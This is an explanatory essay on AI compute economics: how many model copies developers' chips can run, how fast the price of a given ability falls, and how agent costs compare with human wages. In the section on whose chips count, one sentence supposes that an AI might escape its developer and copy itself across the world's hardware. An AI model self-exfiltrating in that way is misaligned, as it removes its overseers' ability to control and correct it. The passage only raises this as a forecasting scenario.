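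About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to running models for users. At the end of the year, that half came to about 870,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run nearly 13 million human-equivalent workers if each chip did as much work as in the October estimate. In April 2025, Dean forecast that the leading company would average 1 million H100-equivalents over the year, which also fits OpenAI's actual growth.

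The number of agents a developer is running is a better measure of how much work its chips do than the number of chips, and Anthropic published an agent count in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000.

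The closest comparison is Dean's forecast of 300,000 copies doing AI research at the leading company in early 2027. Anthropic's count is a tenth of that, with several months still to go. But the count is a poor test of how many copies a company could run. It covers one internal platform and leaves out customers, who use far more of the model's output than Anthropic's staff do. It also reflects how many agents the staff had work for, which may be far below what the hardware could support. At the October estimate's ratio of workers to chips, 30,000 workers would need only about 2,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 1.19 million at the end of 2025.

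An agent also isn't equivalent to a human worker, since it may write much faster than a person or sit waiting for a program to finish. Anthropic checks its agents' actions with a monitoring system, which analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, according to Mint. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. Some of those decisions may have saved an engineer an afternoon of work, while others may have only opened a file, so the count doesn't measure how many people the agents replaced.

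### One company's chips or the world's?

All these estimates assume that the developer runs copies only on hardware it already uses. The BlueDot participants assumed this because rivals would be competing for the same chips and a government might insist on keeping such a system on its own secure hardware. Byrnes, whose low estimate for the brain came up earlier, answered that counting only the developer's own hardware is usually a mistake. If a company had AI that could do any remote job, it could earn more from each rented chip than any other customer could. It could outbid everyone else and use the profits to rent more chips until its AI ran on most of the world's hardware. If two companies had such AI, they would bid against each other, and the cloud providers' chips would run human-level AI whoever won. Byrnes added that the weights might leak, or the AI might escape and copy itself,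 and then no one company's budget would limit the number of copies.

Another commenter pointed out that cloud providers have long contracts with existing customers and that a company needs time to turn a new model into revenue, so most chips would still go to other uses in the first round of buying. Byrnes agreed that such a period was possible but doubted it would matter much, unless the company did something during it that changed what came next.

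The count depends heavily on whose chips are included. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the running chips, and the five leading developers together probably used less than half. If 16 million H100-equivalents all ran models as productively as OpenAI's chips do, the October estimate of 7 million workers would rise to about 230 million. This includes old chips, since running a model is less demanding than training one.

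Events in 2026 support part of Byrnes's argument. AI companies already rent chips from their competitors. Anthropic agreed to take over all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. GPU rental prices rose by about 30%, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. But AI companies have so far increased their share of the world's chips gradually. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with a combined 20% of the total and grow a third faster than the industry take two and a half years to double their share and five to reach about 80%. After that, they can only grow as fast as factories make new chips.

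The developer's own hardware is a reasonable basis for estimating the number of copies in the first months after a breakthrough. For the years that follow, the world's total stock of hardware is a better basis, unless governments or security rules keep the model on a few machines.

### What a developer gains from more chips

A developer that acquires more chips can use them to run more copies and to train a better model. Epoch AI compares the combined gain with the effect of research in the wider economy, where doubling both people and equipment can double output with existing technology and also speeds up the invention of better technology. AI developers gain from invention in the same way, and they also gain from copying their models.

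Under the first section's rule that output is proportional to I × T^c, the number of copies can be a misleading measure of growth in output. Davidson's hypothetical GPT-5 would have taken 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-4, and the hardware that trained it could have run ten times as many copies. If c is 1 and computing for both training and running rises 100-fold, output rises 10,000-fold, so each copy would have to do the work of 1,000 copies of GPT-4. The rule may not hold that far, since the trade-off behind it holds over only a few orders of magnitude.

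Epoch AI also explores what would happen if AI could manufacture its own chips. Let K be the number of chips and q the share of them used for training, and let T now stand for all the training computing built up so far. Then, leaving out a constant:

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K

In the first equation, chips used for running models produce more chips, at a rate that rises with training. In the second, chips used for training add to T. When the number of chips, K, doubles, T eventually doubles too, and the growth rate of K rises by a factor of 2^c. If c is 1, each doubling of K also doubles its growth rate.

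Such growth couldn't continue for long. Epoch AI's model leaves out wear, assumes that all output goes into making chips, and lets output rise in proportion to the number of AI workers, with no limit from factories or materials. Software gains are limited too. Better training reduces the computing needed for a given piece of work, but no system can produce an original token with less than about one FLOP, and further training eventually stops improving performance on a task.

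Another advantage of copies over the same number of people is that they can share what they learn. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* points out that a developer can train one copy on new material and send the change in the weights to all the others. Some readers of the essay doubted how far this goes. Training a model further on one subject tends to make it slightly worse at others, so what a million specialists learn might not fit into one set of weights. Another reader replied that developers already combine updates from thousands of chips whenever they train a large model. A harder objection to answer is that a million identical copies share the same blind spots, so adding more does little to catch mistakes they all make.

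## How fast the price of a given ability falls

A count of copies is accurate only for its date, because a given ability gets cheaper to run every year. A model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 by October 2024, according to Stanford University figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Estimates of how fast the price usually falls range from 40% a year to a factor of 900 a year, largely because researchers measure different things.

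### Following the cheapest model

The price of a fixed ability is the lowest price at a given date for reaching a set level of performance. Researchers measure its fall in three steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it.
2. At each date, find the cheapest model that reaches the score.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of those prices. A straight line on a log scale means that the price falls by the same factor every year, and the slope gives the factor.

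*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2025) tracks the price of reaching fixed benchmark scores. One is GPT-3's score of 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $20 in September 2022. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68% and cost $2. The paper's fitted trend shows the price of matching GPT-3's score falling about twelvefold a year.

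Across six benchmarks and about three years of models, the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest falls all came in the latest year of data, and Epoch AI was less sure that those would last. Over such a short period, one or two cheap new models can make the fitted line very steep.

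These prices are per token, so they don't account for how many tokens a model uses. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so a model can be cheaper per token and still cost more per answer. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) conceded that Epoch AI's 2025 figures were not ideal for this reason. It was a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that long reasoning makes the best AI persistently expensive to use.

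Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, first posted in November 2025, priced whole benchmark runs instead. They multiplied the tokens each model used by its lowest listed price, which they recovered from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. They covered graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (a mock version of the AIME exam) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). After discarding any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, they fitted this equation to each benchmark:

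log(price of a run) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further points are harder to gain. The coefficient c is the yearly change in log price at a constant score, and it corresponds to prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Putting the discarded models back in reduced the rate by almost half. The science estimate uses 138 prices for 93 models, but the software estimate uses only 21 prices for 19 models and is much less certain.

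Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why they found slower price declines than Cottier and colleagues. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data began a year or more later, after an early period when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Both groups found that the price of high scores falls fastest. Among models in the top band of GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell by a factor of 31 per year, compared with 1.7 in the bottom band.

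Emberson and Roodman, also of Epoch AI, found in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026) that the average cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 47% a quarter from 2023, or by a factor of about 13 a year. They too priced whole answers, and looked for the cheapest way to reach each score across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists their five benchmarks as GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME, the first three tiers of FrontierMath, chess puzzles and puzzles about unfamiliar games. By comparison, the cost of DNA sequencing fell by a factor of 1.84 a year between 2001 and 2025, and the cost of computing fell by a factor of 1.51 a year between 1940 and 2001.

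Their best-known example is a score of 81.25% on GPQA Diamond, which OpenAI's o3 reached at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, reached it at $0.0004 a question. The price had fallen by a factor of 725, which is a factor of more than 80 a year. This is far above the average, because the price of a score falls fastest when the score has just been reached. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the cost falls by 66% a quarter at first (a factor of about 75 a year) and by 32% a quarter two years later (a factor of less than 5 a year).

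The pace also depends on the task. The cost fell by 39% to 43% a quarter on the games, or by a factor of 7 to 9 a year, and by 50% to 52% a quarter on mathematics, or by a factor of 16 to 19 a year. Emberson and Roodman warn against treating these figures as exact, because they have only three years of data and could reasonably have averaged the data in several ways. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that their prices for the years before 2023 are extrapolated.

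### Averaging the whole market

Few customers switch to the cheapest adequate model every month, so the prices they pay can fall much more slowly. Suppose that a market has two models in January and that a third has joined them by December:

| Model | Capability | January price | December price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | $10 | $10 |
| B | 1 | $1 | $1 |
| C | 2 | not on sale | $1 |

Four reasonable measures of the price change give four answers:

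- Neither A nor B changed its price, so an index that follows each model's own price shows no fall.
- The average listed price (the geometric mean, which suits prices that differ by large factors) went from $3.16 to $2.15, a fall of 32%.
- Adjusted for quality, the average fell by 48%. A regression on these listings shows that one more point of capability multiplies the price by about 5.2. Average capability rose by a sixth of a point, which should have raised the average price by about 32%, yet the price fell by that much.
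- The cheapest model with a capability of 2 cost $10 in January and $1 in December, a fall of 90%.

C's price becomes the lowest as soon as it goes on sale, but the average covers three models and still includes A at $10.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) calculates price indexes from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. It rates the models' capability on a single scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the index that follows each model's own price fell by 7% a year (0.07 in logs). The quality-adjusted index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

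The average posted price rose by about 7% a year. All of the adjusted fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of it came in two months: February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when the small versions of GPT-5 did. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu's figures, from November 2026, replace those of an August version, which reported a log fall of 0.73 a year. The last month of prices in the August version came from a different source, and the switch looked like a price cut.

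Zhu also tried other ways of measuring the fall, which give very different rates:

| Measure | Log fall a year | Times cheaper a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own price | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| Quality-adjusted average | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| Cheapest model above the January 2025 median capability | 0.46 | 1.6 |
| Cheapest model above the January 2025 top-quarter mark | 0.84 | 2.3 |
| Quality-adjusted average, 56 models with usage data, 2025 only | 1.94 | 7 |
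| The same 56 models, weighted by usage | 3.07 | 22 |

Even when Zhu followed the cheapest model, the price fell only about twofold a year (third and fourth rows), so averaging isn't the only reason for his low rates. His prices are per token, so they miss any saving from shorter reasoning. He also tracked ability levels that many models had already passed, and Gundlach and colleagues and Emberson and Roodman also found slower falls at such levels. The last two rows cover only one marketplace, OpenRouter, for one year, but they suggest that an unweighted average understates the fall for customers who shop around.

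Zhu's estimates were too uncertain to show whether the price per completed task had risen or fallen after adjusting for quality. He had token counts from only one date, in July or August 2026, and had to assume that each model had always used the same number of tokens. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, so his result does not contradict theirs.

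Forecasts depend heavily on the rate chosen. Epoch AI imagines that copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If the price falls tenfold a year, the same job costs $500 after two years. If it falls by Zhu's 40% a year, the job still costs $18,000. The faster rate is the better guide for a buyer who checks every few months for a cheaper model that can do the job. A company that builds its software around one model and keeps using it will see the price fall by closer to 7% a year.

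### Why prices fall

Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall in price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The price of renting chips can also rise, as it did in 2026.

To separate the other causes, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. After they divided the price fall for these models by the improvement in chips, a fall of about threefold a year remained. They attribute this to better algorithms, broadly defined to include training methods and model design. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their figure for GPQA Diamond, 3.22 times a year. It also cites an older estimate that the computing needed for a fixed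 score in image recognition halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5 times a year.

The threefold rate matters most for the number of copies. If a given ability takes a third as much computing each year as the year before, the same chips can run three times as many copies of it. A price war makes copies cheaper to rent but doesn't increase the number the chips can run.

Much of the improvement in algorithms comes from smaller models. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger model's written reasoning. They also build models that use only some of their weights for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a DeepSeek design with 671 billion weights that uses only 37 billion at a time, which cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of 18.

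Faster inference software gets more tokens out of the same chips. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once, which is quicker than generating them one by one. Other programs compress the results each copy stores in memory, or allocate that memory in small blocks as needed, so that more copies fit on each chip. A model can also do less computation by using only part of the earlier text when it produces a token.

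Newer models often reach the same answer with less reasoning. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini on a high reasoning setting used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting used about 5 million to reach the same score. According to Epoch AI, the run became about three times cheaper in eight months, or five times at a yearly rate. The number of tokens fell more than eightfold, so the cost per token must have nearly tripled. An index of price per token would therefore have risen even though the same score became cheaper to reach.

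In a more recent case, Lazarevič's *AI měla zdražit. Místo toho začíná cenová válka* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, Opus 5. According to the article, Anthropic says a typical task costs about 40% less because the newer model also uses fewer tokens.

Competition lowers prices even when the cost of running a model stays the same. Du collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and found that the market changed around May 2024. OpenAI had just launched GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had entered with a model at $0.14. Over three years, market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 on a standard scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model at $0.55, OpenAI was charging $15 for o1. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power, though DeepSeek's model may also have been cheaper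 to run.

Other evidence supports this. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden price drop among mid-scoring closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, but no matching drop among open-weight ones. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until rivals catch up, which would explain why prices fall fastest at the start. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that competition is shifting towards cost and reliability. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026.

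Competition can reduce a profit margin only until none is left. According to Lazarevič, Michal Bláha, founder of the Czech watchdog Hlídač státu, argues that AI companies already charge unsustainably little to win customers, and will raise prices when they need to recover their spending on chips and data centres. If Bláha is right, part of the measured fall in prices is a temporary subsidy, but Lazarevič thinks recent price cuts are evidence against his view.

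### Do benchmarks exaggerate the fall?

All of these rates depend on the assumption that two models with the same score have the same ability. If a benchmark's questions leak into a model's training data, the model's score overstates its ability. Old questions have had more time to leak into the training data of newer models, so a cheap new model may appear to match an expensive old one when it doesn't.

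Zhu looked for signs of contamination in the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones on his scale, checking whether each gave different results for models of similar overall capability from different years. Six of the nine he could test did, which fits contamination, though models from different years also differ in other ways. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it did change the gaps between them, which his index depends on. Under his main method, the estimated fall in log price shrank from 0.51 to 0.34 a year, a change within the margin of error. Under another method it shrank from 0.89 to 0.38, well outside the margin of error.

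The same proportional cut would reduce Emberson and Roodman's figure from a 13-fold fall in price each year to a 3- to 6-fold fall, which would still be very fast. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* also argues that training to the test cannot explain the whole result.

The brittleness of small models is harder to correct for. Epoch AI says that heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle overall, meaning that they fail more easily when a task differs from what they were trained on. A small model might match a large one on exam questions but fail at a job with many steps. Epoch AI also thinks that models below a certain size probably can't be made into good general-purpose agents, however much distillation is used. The price of dependable work may therefore fall more slowly than the price of a given test score,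 and may stop falling sooner. Even with these caveats, Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

### When others can run the same ability

While a developer keeps a model's weights private, customers can use it only on the developer's terms. Once an open-weight model matches it, anyone with enough chips can run the open one. In 2024 one estimate put open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones. By May 2026 the lag was about four months, according to work by Edwards and Emberson listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

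Open-weight models compete better on price than on peak performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 they offered most of the best deals on GPQA Diamond at low and medium cost, while closed models had the highest scores. Ordinary users don't wait much longer than companies do for a given ability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, though models that small are the most likely to be brittle.

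With a four-month lag, rivals can soon run models with similar scores on their own chips, so a developer has little time in which it alone decides how many copies of a model with a new ability can run.

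## What the newest systems cost compared with human workers

The price of the best available performance can rise even while the price of any given level of performance falls. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which running a model becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much computing. Reaching the new score then costs ten times what the old record originally cost, even though matching that record now costs only a tenth as much as before.

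New models need more computing power partly because they gain ability by producing more tokens. They reason at greater length, and when they work as agents, using software tools, they also run programs, read the results and try again.

People also charge more for longer tasks, so AI becomes less competitive on cost only if its price per task rises faster than the length of the tasks. If a new model handles tasks three times as long for three times the money, it costs the same as before relative to an engineer.

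### The hourly cost of an AI agent

To find out which is growing faster, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) compares models by hourly cost, the cost of having an AI do a task divided by the hours a skilled human needs for it. If a model costs $20 to run on a task that takes an engineer two hours, its hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

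Ord worked from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. It plots each model's 50% time horizon against the amount the model may spend on a task, with both axes on log scales. His analysis has three steps:

1. Draw lines of constant hourly cost. A model that spends C dollars to reach a horizon of T hours has an hourly cost of h = C/T, so log T = log C − log h. Every hourly cost is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper ones lie further to the left.
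2. For each model, find the cheapest of these lines that its curve touches. Ord calls the point where they touch the sweet spot. Up to there, doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon, and beyond it, doubling the budget less than doubles the horizon.
3. Find the point where extra spending almost stops helping. Ord puts this saturation point where a 10% larger budget extends the horizon by only 1%, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

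A human engineer cost at least $120 an hour, and about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. The models were all cheaper at the task lengths where they were most cost-effective, ranging from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3.

The newest systems cost far more per hour near the limit of their abilities. Grok 4's hourly cost rose to $13 where its curve flattened. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so its budget per task rose from about $10 to $240, although the tasks were less than three times as long. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as the human engineer, and still failed half the time.

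Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that METR's trend in time horizons partly reflects unsustainable spending. He compares record-setting AI to Formula 1, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical. If he is right, businesses' practical use of AI will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

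Ord has doubts about the OpenAI prices, which METR seems to have estimated from the price of an older model, o1. The true costs might be several times lower. Since o3 and GPT-5 were among the most expensive models on the chart, correcting their prices downward would reduce their hourly costs and weaken the upward trend. His sample was also small, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date.

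His method also tends to overstate the cost of a typical task. The budget on METR's chart is the most a model may spend on any one task, and many tasks need much less. A larger budget can raise the time horizon by letting the model finish a few very long tasks. Suppose a model needs $40 to finish some four-hour tasks, and these successes raise its horizon to two hours. Ord would divide $40 by two and get $20 an hour, although the model did the four-hour tasks for $10 an hour.

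### How long the high price lasts

Epoch AI replied in February 2026, mainly to another of Ord's essays. It agreed that harder tasks often need more steps and that the cost can be significant at first. But every model in Ord's cost analysis was among the best available when it was released, so the analysis couldn't show how quickly cheaper models caught up. If prices fall fivefold to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the $50,000 web interface mentioned earlier would cost between $500 and $2,000 after two years.

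A short formula gives the time until a new ability costs no more than a person. If it starts at k times the human cost and its price falls by a factor of f each year, then:

years to wait = log k ÷ log f

Ord's figures for o3 give a k of about 2.9, so the wait is six to eight months at Epoch AI's rates, or about two years if prices fall by only 40% a year. The wait gets longer with each new ability only if k keeps growing, so Ord's prediction that businesses will fall further behind depends on his evidence that hourly costs are rising from one model to the next.

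The two sides also disagree about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Ord noticed that in OpenAI's results for o1, using 100 times as much computing to run the model raised its score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computing for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. He calculated that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much computing to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in the computing used to run the model. Epoch AI replied that the published charts had few data points and no numbers on the computing axis, and that better training methods might have improved the returns since then.

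Ord has shown that the last gains in a model's time horizon can be very expensive. His evidence that newer models cost more per hour than older ones is weaker, because it relies on a few models with uncertain prices. Epoch AI has good evidence that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls quickly, but a company that wants a new ability in the first month it is available still has to pay the initial price.

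### The budget at which people become cheaper

METR (2026) has since compared people and agents on a single problem, including the cost of experiments. It measured what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more on a smaller budget, and the person would achieve more on a larger one.

METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that making the training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500 and called it highly uncertain. It then had agents work on a record-setting version from March 2026, which trained the model in about 86 seconds.

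The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested the final programs, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated expenditure horizons of between zero and $3,000. At METR's rate for human work, $3,000 buys a speed-up of about 1.2%, so even the best agent stopped being good value after a very small gain.

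Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR had given the agents constant access to four H100 servers, and thinks the agents used them inefficiently. It expects that a better setup would make the same gains much cheaper, but probably wouldn't increase the largest gain the agents could reach.

Even if an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, running it twice does not double the gain. According to METR, this is because agents can find only some kinds of improvement. Once one agent has found those, a second has little left to discover, while a person can still find others. METR expects that agents' returns will eventually diminish no faster than people's, in which case people would not become the better buy at any budget.

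### What record scores cost

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-performing model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This estimate covers three benchmarks, with only five to seven record-setting models on each. After they adjusted for the cost of the run, scores on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond rose only about half as fast, while most of the improvement on competition mathematics and software repairs remained. In mathematics, a model that cost $0.10 to run could match the score of a model that had cost $1 to run about three months earlier.

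The best model costs much more than models that score only slightly lower. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on its general index, one point more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but cost about three times as much per task. Sol cost $1.04 per task, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 for about 80% less than Sol.

The cost of running AI systems on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks designed to be easy for people and hard for machines, has varied widely. Gundlach and colleagues report that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 on the first version at a high reasoning setting. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the top entry in a public competition scored 24% on the second version for $0.20 per task. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 scored more than 90% on both versions, at a cost per task that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls negligible.

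Costs were high again on the third version, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player must work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores and total costs for two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations.

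| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |

More reasoning often made the run cheaper here, perhaps because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. So a better score doesn't always require a larger budget, even on a new benchmark.

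Astra probably cost much more per game than ARC Prize's human testers, although on its maximum setting it needed fewer moves than the typical tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize paid testers $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. They attempted about nine games a session, so a completed game cost about $18. At that rate, the $18,817 spent on Astra's best run would have paid for people to complete more than 1,000 games, and the benchmark almost certainly has far fewer. Across all the games and reasoning settings that ARC Prize tried, both harnesses solved only 167 combinations of game and setting.

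### Counting the failures

When most attempts fail, the successful ones can account for a tiny part of the total cost. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of five models on 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 to spend per attempt, and had to write a proof or disproof that the proof-checking software Lean could verify. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

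Epoch AI then let Astra try again, often with larger budgets, and it solved five of the problems at least once. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, and less than $5,500 altogether. Including failures, the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, which is far more than the successful attempts alone would suggest.

AI companies often announce only their successes, which Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call giving "a numerator without a denominator". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of ten mathematical problems that an early version of Astra solved. The company didn't say how many other problems it had failed to solve. If it had spent the same amount on each of 100 problems and solved only those ten, each solution would have cost up to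 $20,000.

It is hard to say whether $44,000 is expensive, because nobody had solved these problems when Epoch AI chose them in August 2026. That price may soon be out of date. By late October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

### Comparisons with wages

On more ordinary work, AI looks much cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does. The GPT-5 estimate is based on its typical token use, at $10 per million tokens. It is lower than Ord's $13 to $120 an hour for the same model, mainly because Ord used the budget that GPT-5 needed to reach a given horizon.

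Small software repairs can cost even less. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the model Kimi K3 2,700 times on five such repairs. The average run cost about $0.12 on the lowest reasoning setting and $0.56 on the highest. Replacing a full problem description with a brief request raised the cost by 30%, because the model had to work out the missing details. Smékal also cites an earlier finding that two identical runs can differ by a factor of 30 in the tokens they use, which makes the cost of a single task hard to predict.

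OpenAI compared costs across a wider range of work in *GDPval* (2025), a test with tasks from 44 occupations. It reported that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts. Those figures cover only the model's running time and token charges, not the time people spend checking the work, asking for changes and fitting it into the rest of a project.

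Suppose a task takes an engineer one hour and costs $120, the hourly rate on Ord's chart. An agent attempting the same task reads 500,000 tokens and writes 300,000 per attempt. Willison gives GPT-6 Astra's prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so each attempt costs $5 + $15 = $20. The agent succeeds half the time, and checking each attempt takes the engineer 15 minutes, which costs $30.

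If a is the cost of an attempt, k the cost of checking it and p the chance of success, then trying until one attempt works costs on average:

cost of a finished task = (a + k) ÷ p

| Case | Cost of a finished task |
|---|---|
| The engineer does it | $120 |
| The agent always succeeds and nobody checks | $20 |
| The agent succeeds half the time and checking is free | $40 |
| Checking takes 15 minutes | $100 |
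| Checking takes 15 minutes and tokens are free | $60 |
| Checking takes 15 minutes and the agent succeeds 90% of the time | $56 |
| Checking takes 30 minutes | $160 |

The agent costs a sixth as much as the engineer if only tokens are counted, but it saves only a sixth of the cost when the engineer has to check its work. Raising the agent's success rate to 90% would save slightly more than making the tokens free. Agents have the greatest cost advantage where a computer can check the result, as Lean does with proofs.

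The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Astra solved one Erdős problem in all six attempts and failed every attempt at most of the others. If an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest, retrying wastes money. The employer should let it try once and give the failures to the engineer, which costs an average of $20 + $30 + half of $120, or $110. Mistakes that the engineer misses would add to the cost.

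Building a system can also cost more than the work it replaces is worth. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg and colleagues found that computer vision would save US businesses money only on tasks that account for 23% of the wages they pay for vision work, such as inspecting goods. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees’*, reports this as 23% of roles in which vision is a primary part of the work, but a role can include many tasks that don't involve vision. Svanberg's study estimated the cost of building a system for each task, and many businesses didn't have enough of the work to recover that cost. Models that can do many tasks without special training have since made this less of a problem.

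The headline of Rogelberg's article is a remark by Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, about his own team. Catanzaro leads research on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. That research takes a great deal of computing whether or not AI replaces anyone, so his remark is weak evidence about whether an AI agent costs more than a person for the same task. Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company's spending on AI coding tools had already exceeded the budget he thought he would need. That could easily happen even if each task were cheap, because engineers use a cheap tool more often.

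### Why scarce chips can keep prices high

Customers may have to pay much more for an AI than it costs to run. Suppose an AI programmer costs $5 an hour to run, and the world has enough chips to run a million of them. Suppose also that companies have two million jobs in which an AI programmer would be worth at least $40 an hour to them. At any price below $40 an hour, companies will want more AI programmers than the chips can run, so they will bid the price up to at least $40. The chips' owners and the model's developer will share the difference of at least $35 an hour.

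Human wages limit the price of AI, because an employer won't pay more for an AI than it saves on wages, after subtracting the cost of failures and checking. As manufacturers make more chips, the price should fall towards the cost of making and running them. In the meantime, it can rise even as models become more efficient, just as GPU rents rose in 2026.

A chip shortage also makes running costs harder to infer from prices. Gundlach and colleagues use the price of open-weight models as a guide to running cost. But the companies that offer those models rent or buy chips in the same market, so a shortage raises their prices too. Comparing open-weight models with closed ones can therefore reveal the developer's profit margin, but not how much the shortage adds to prices.

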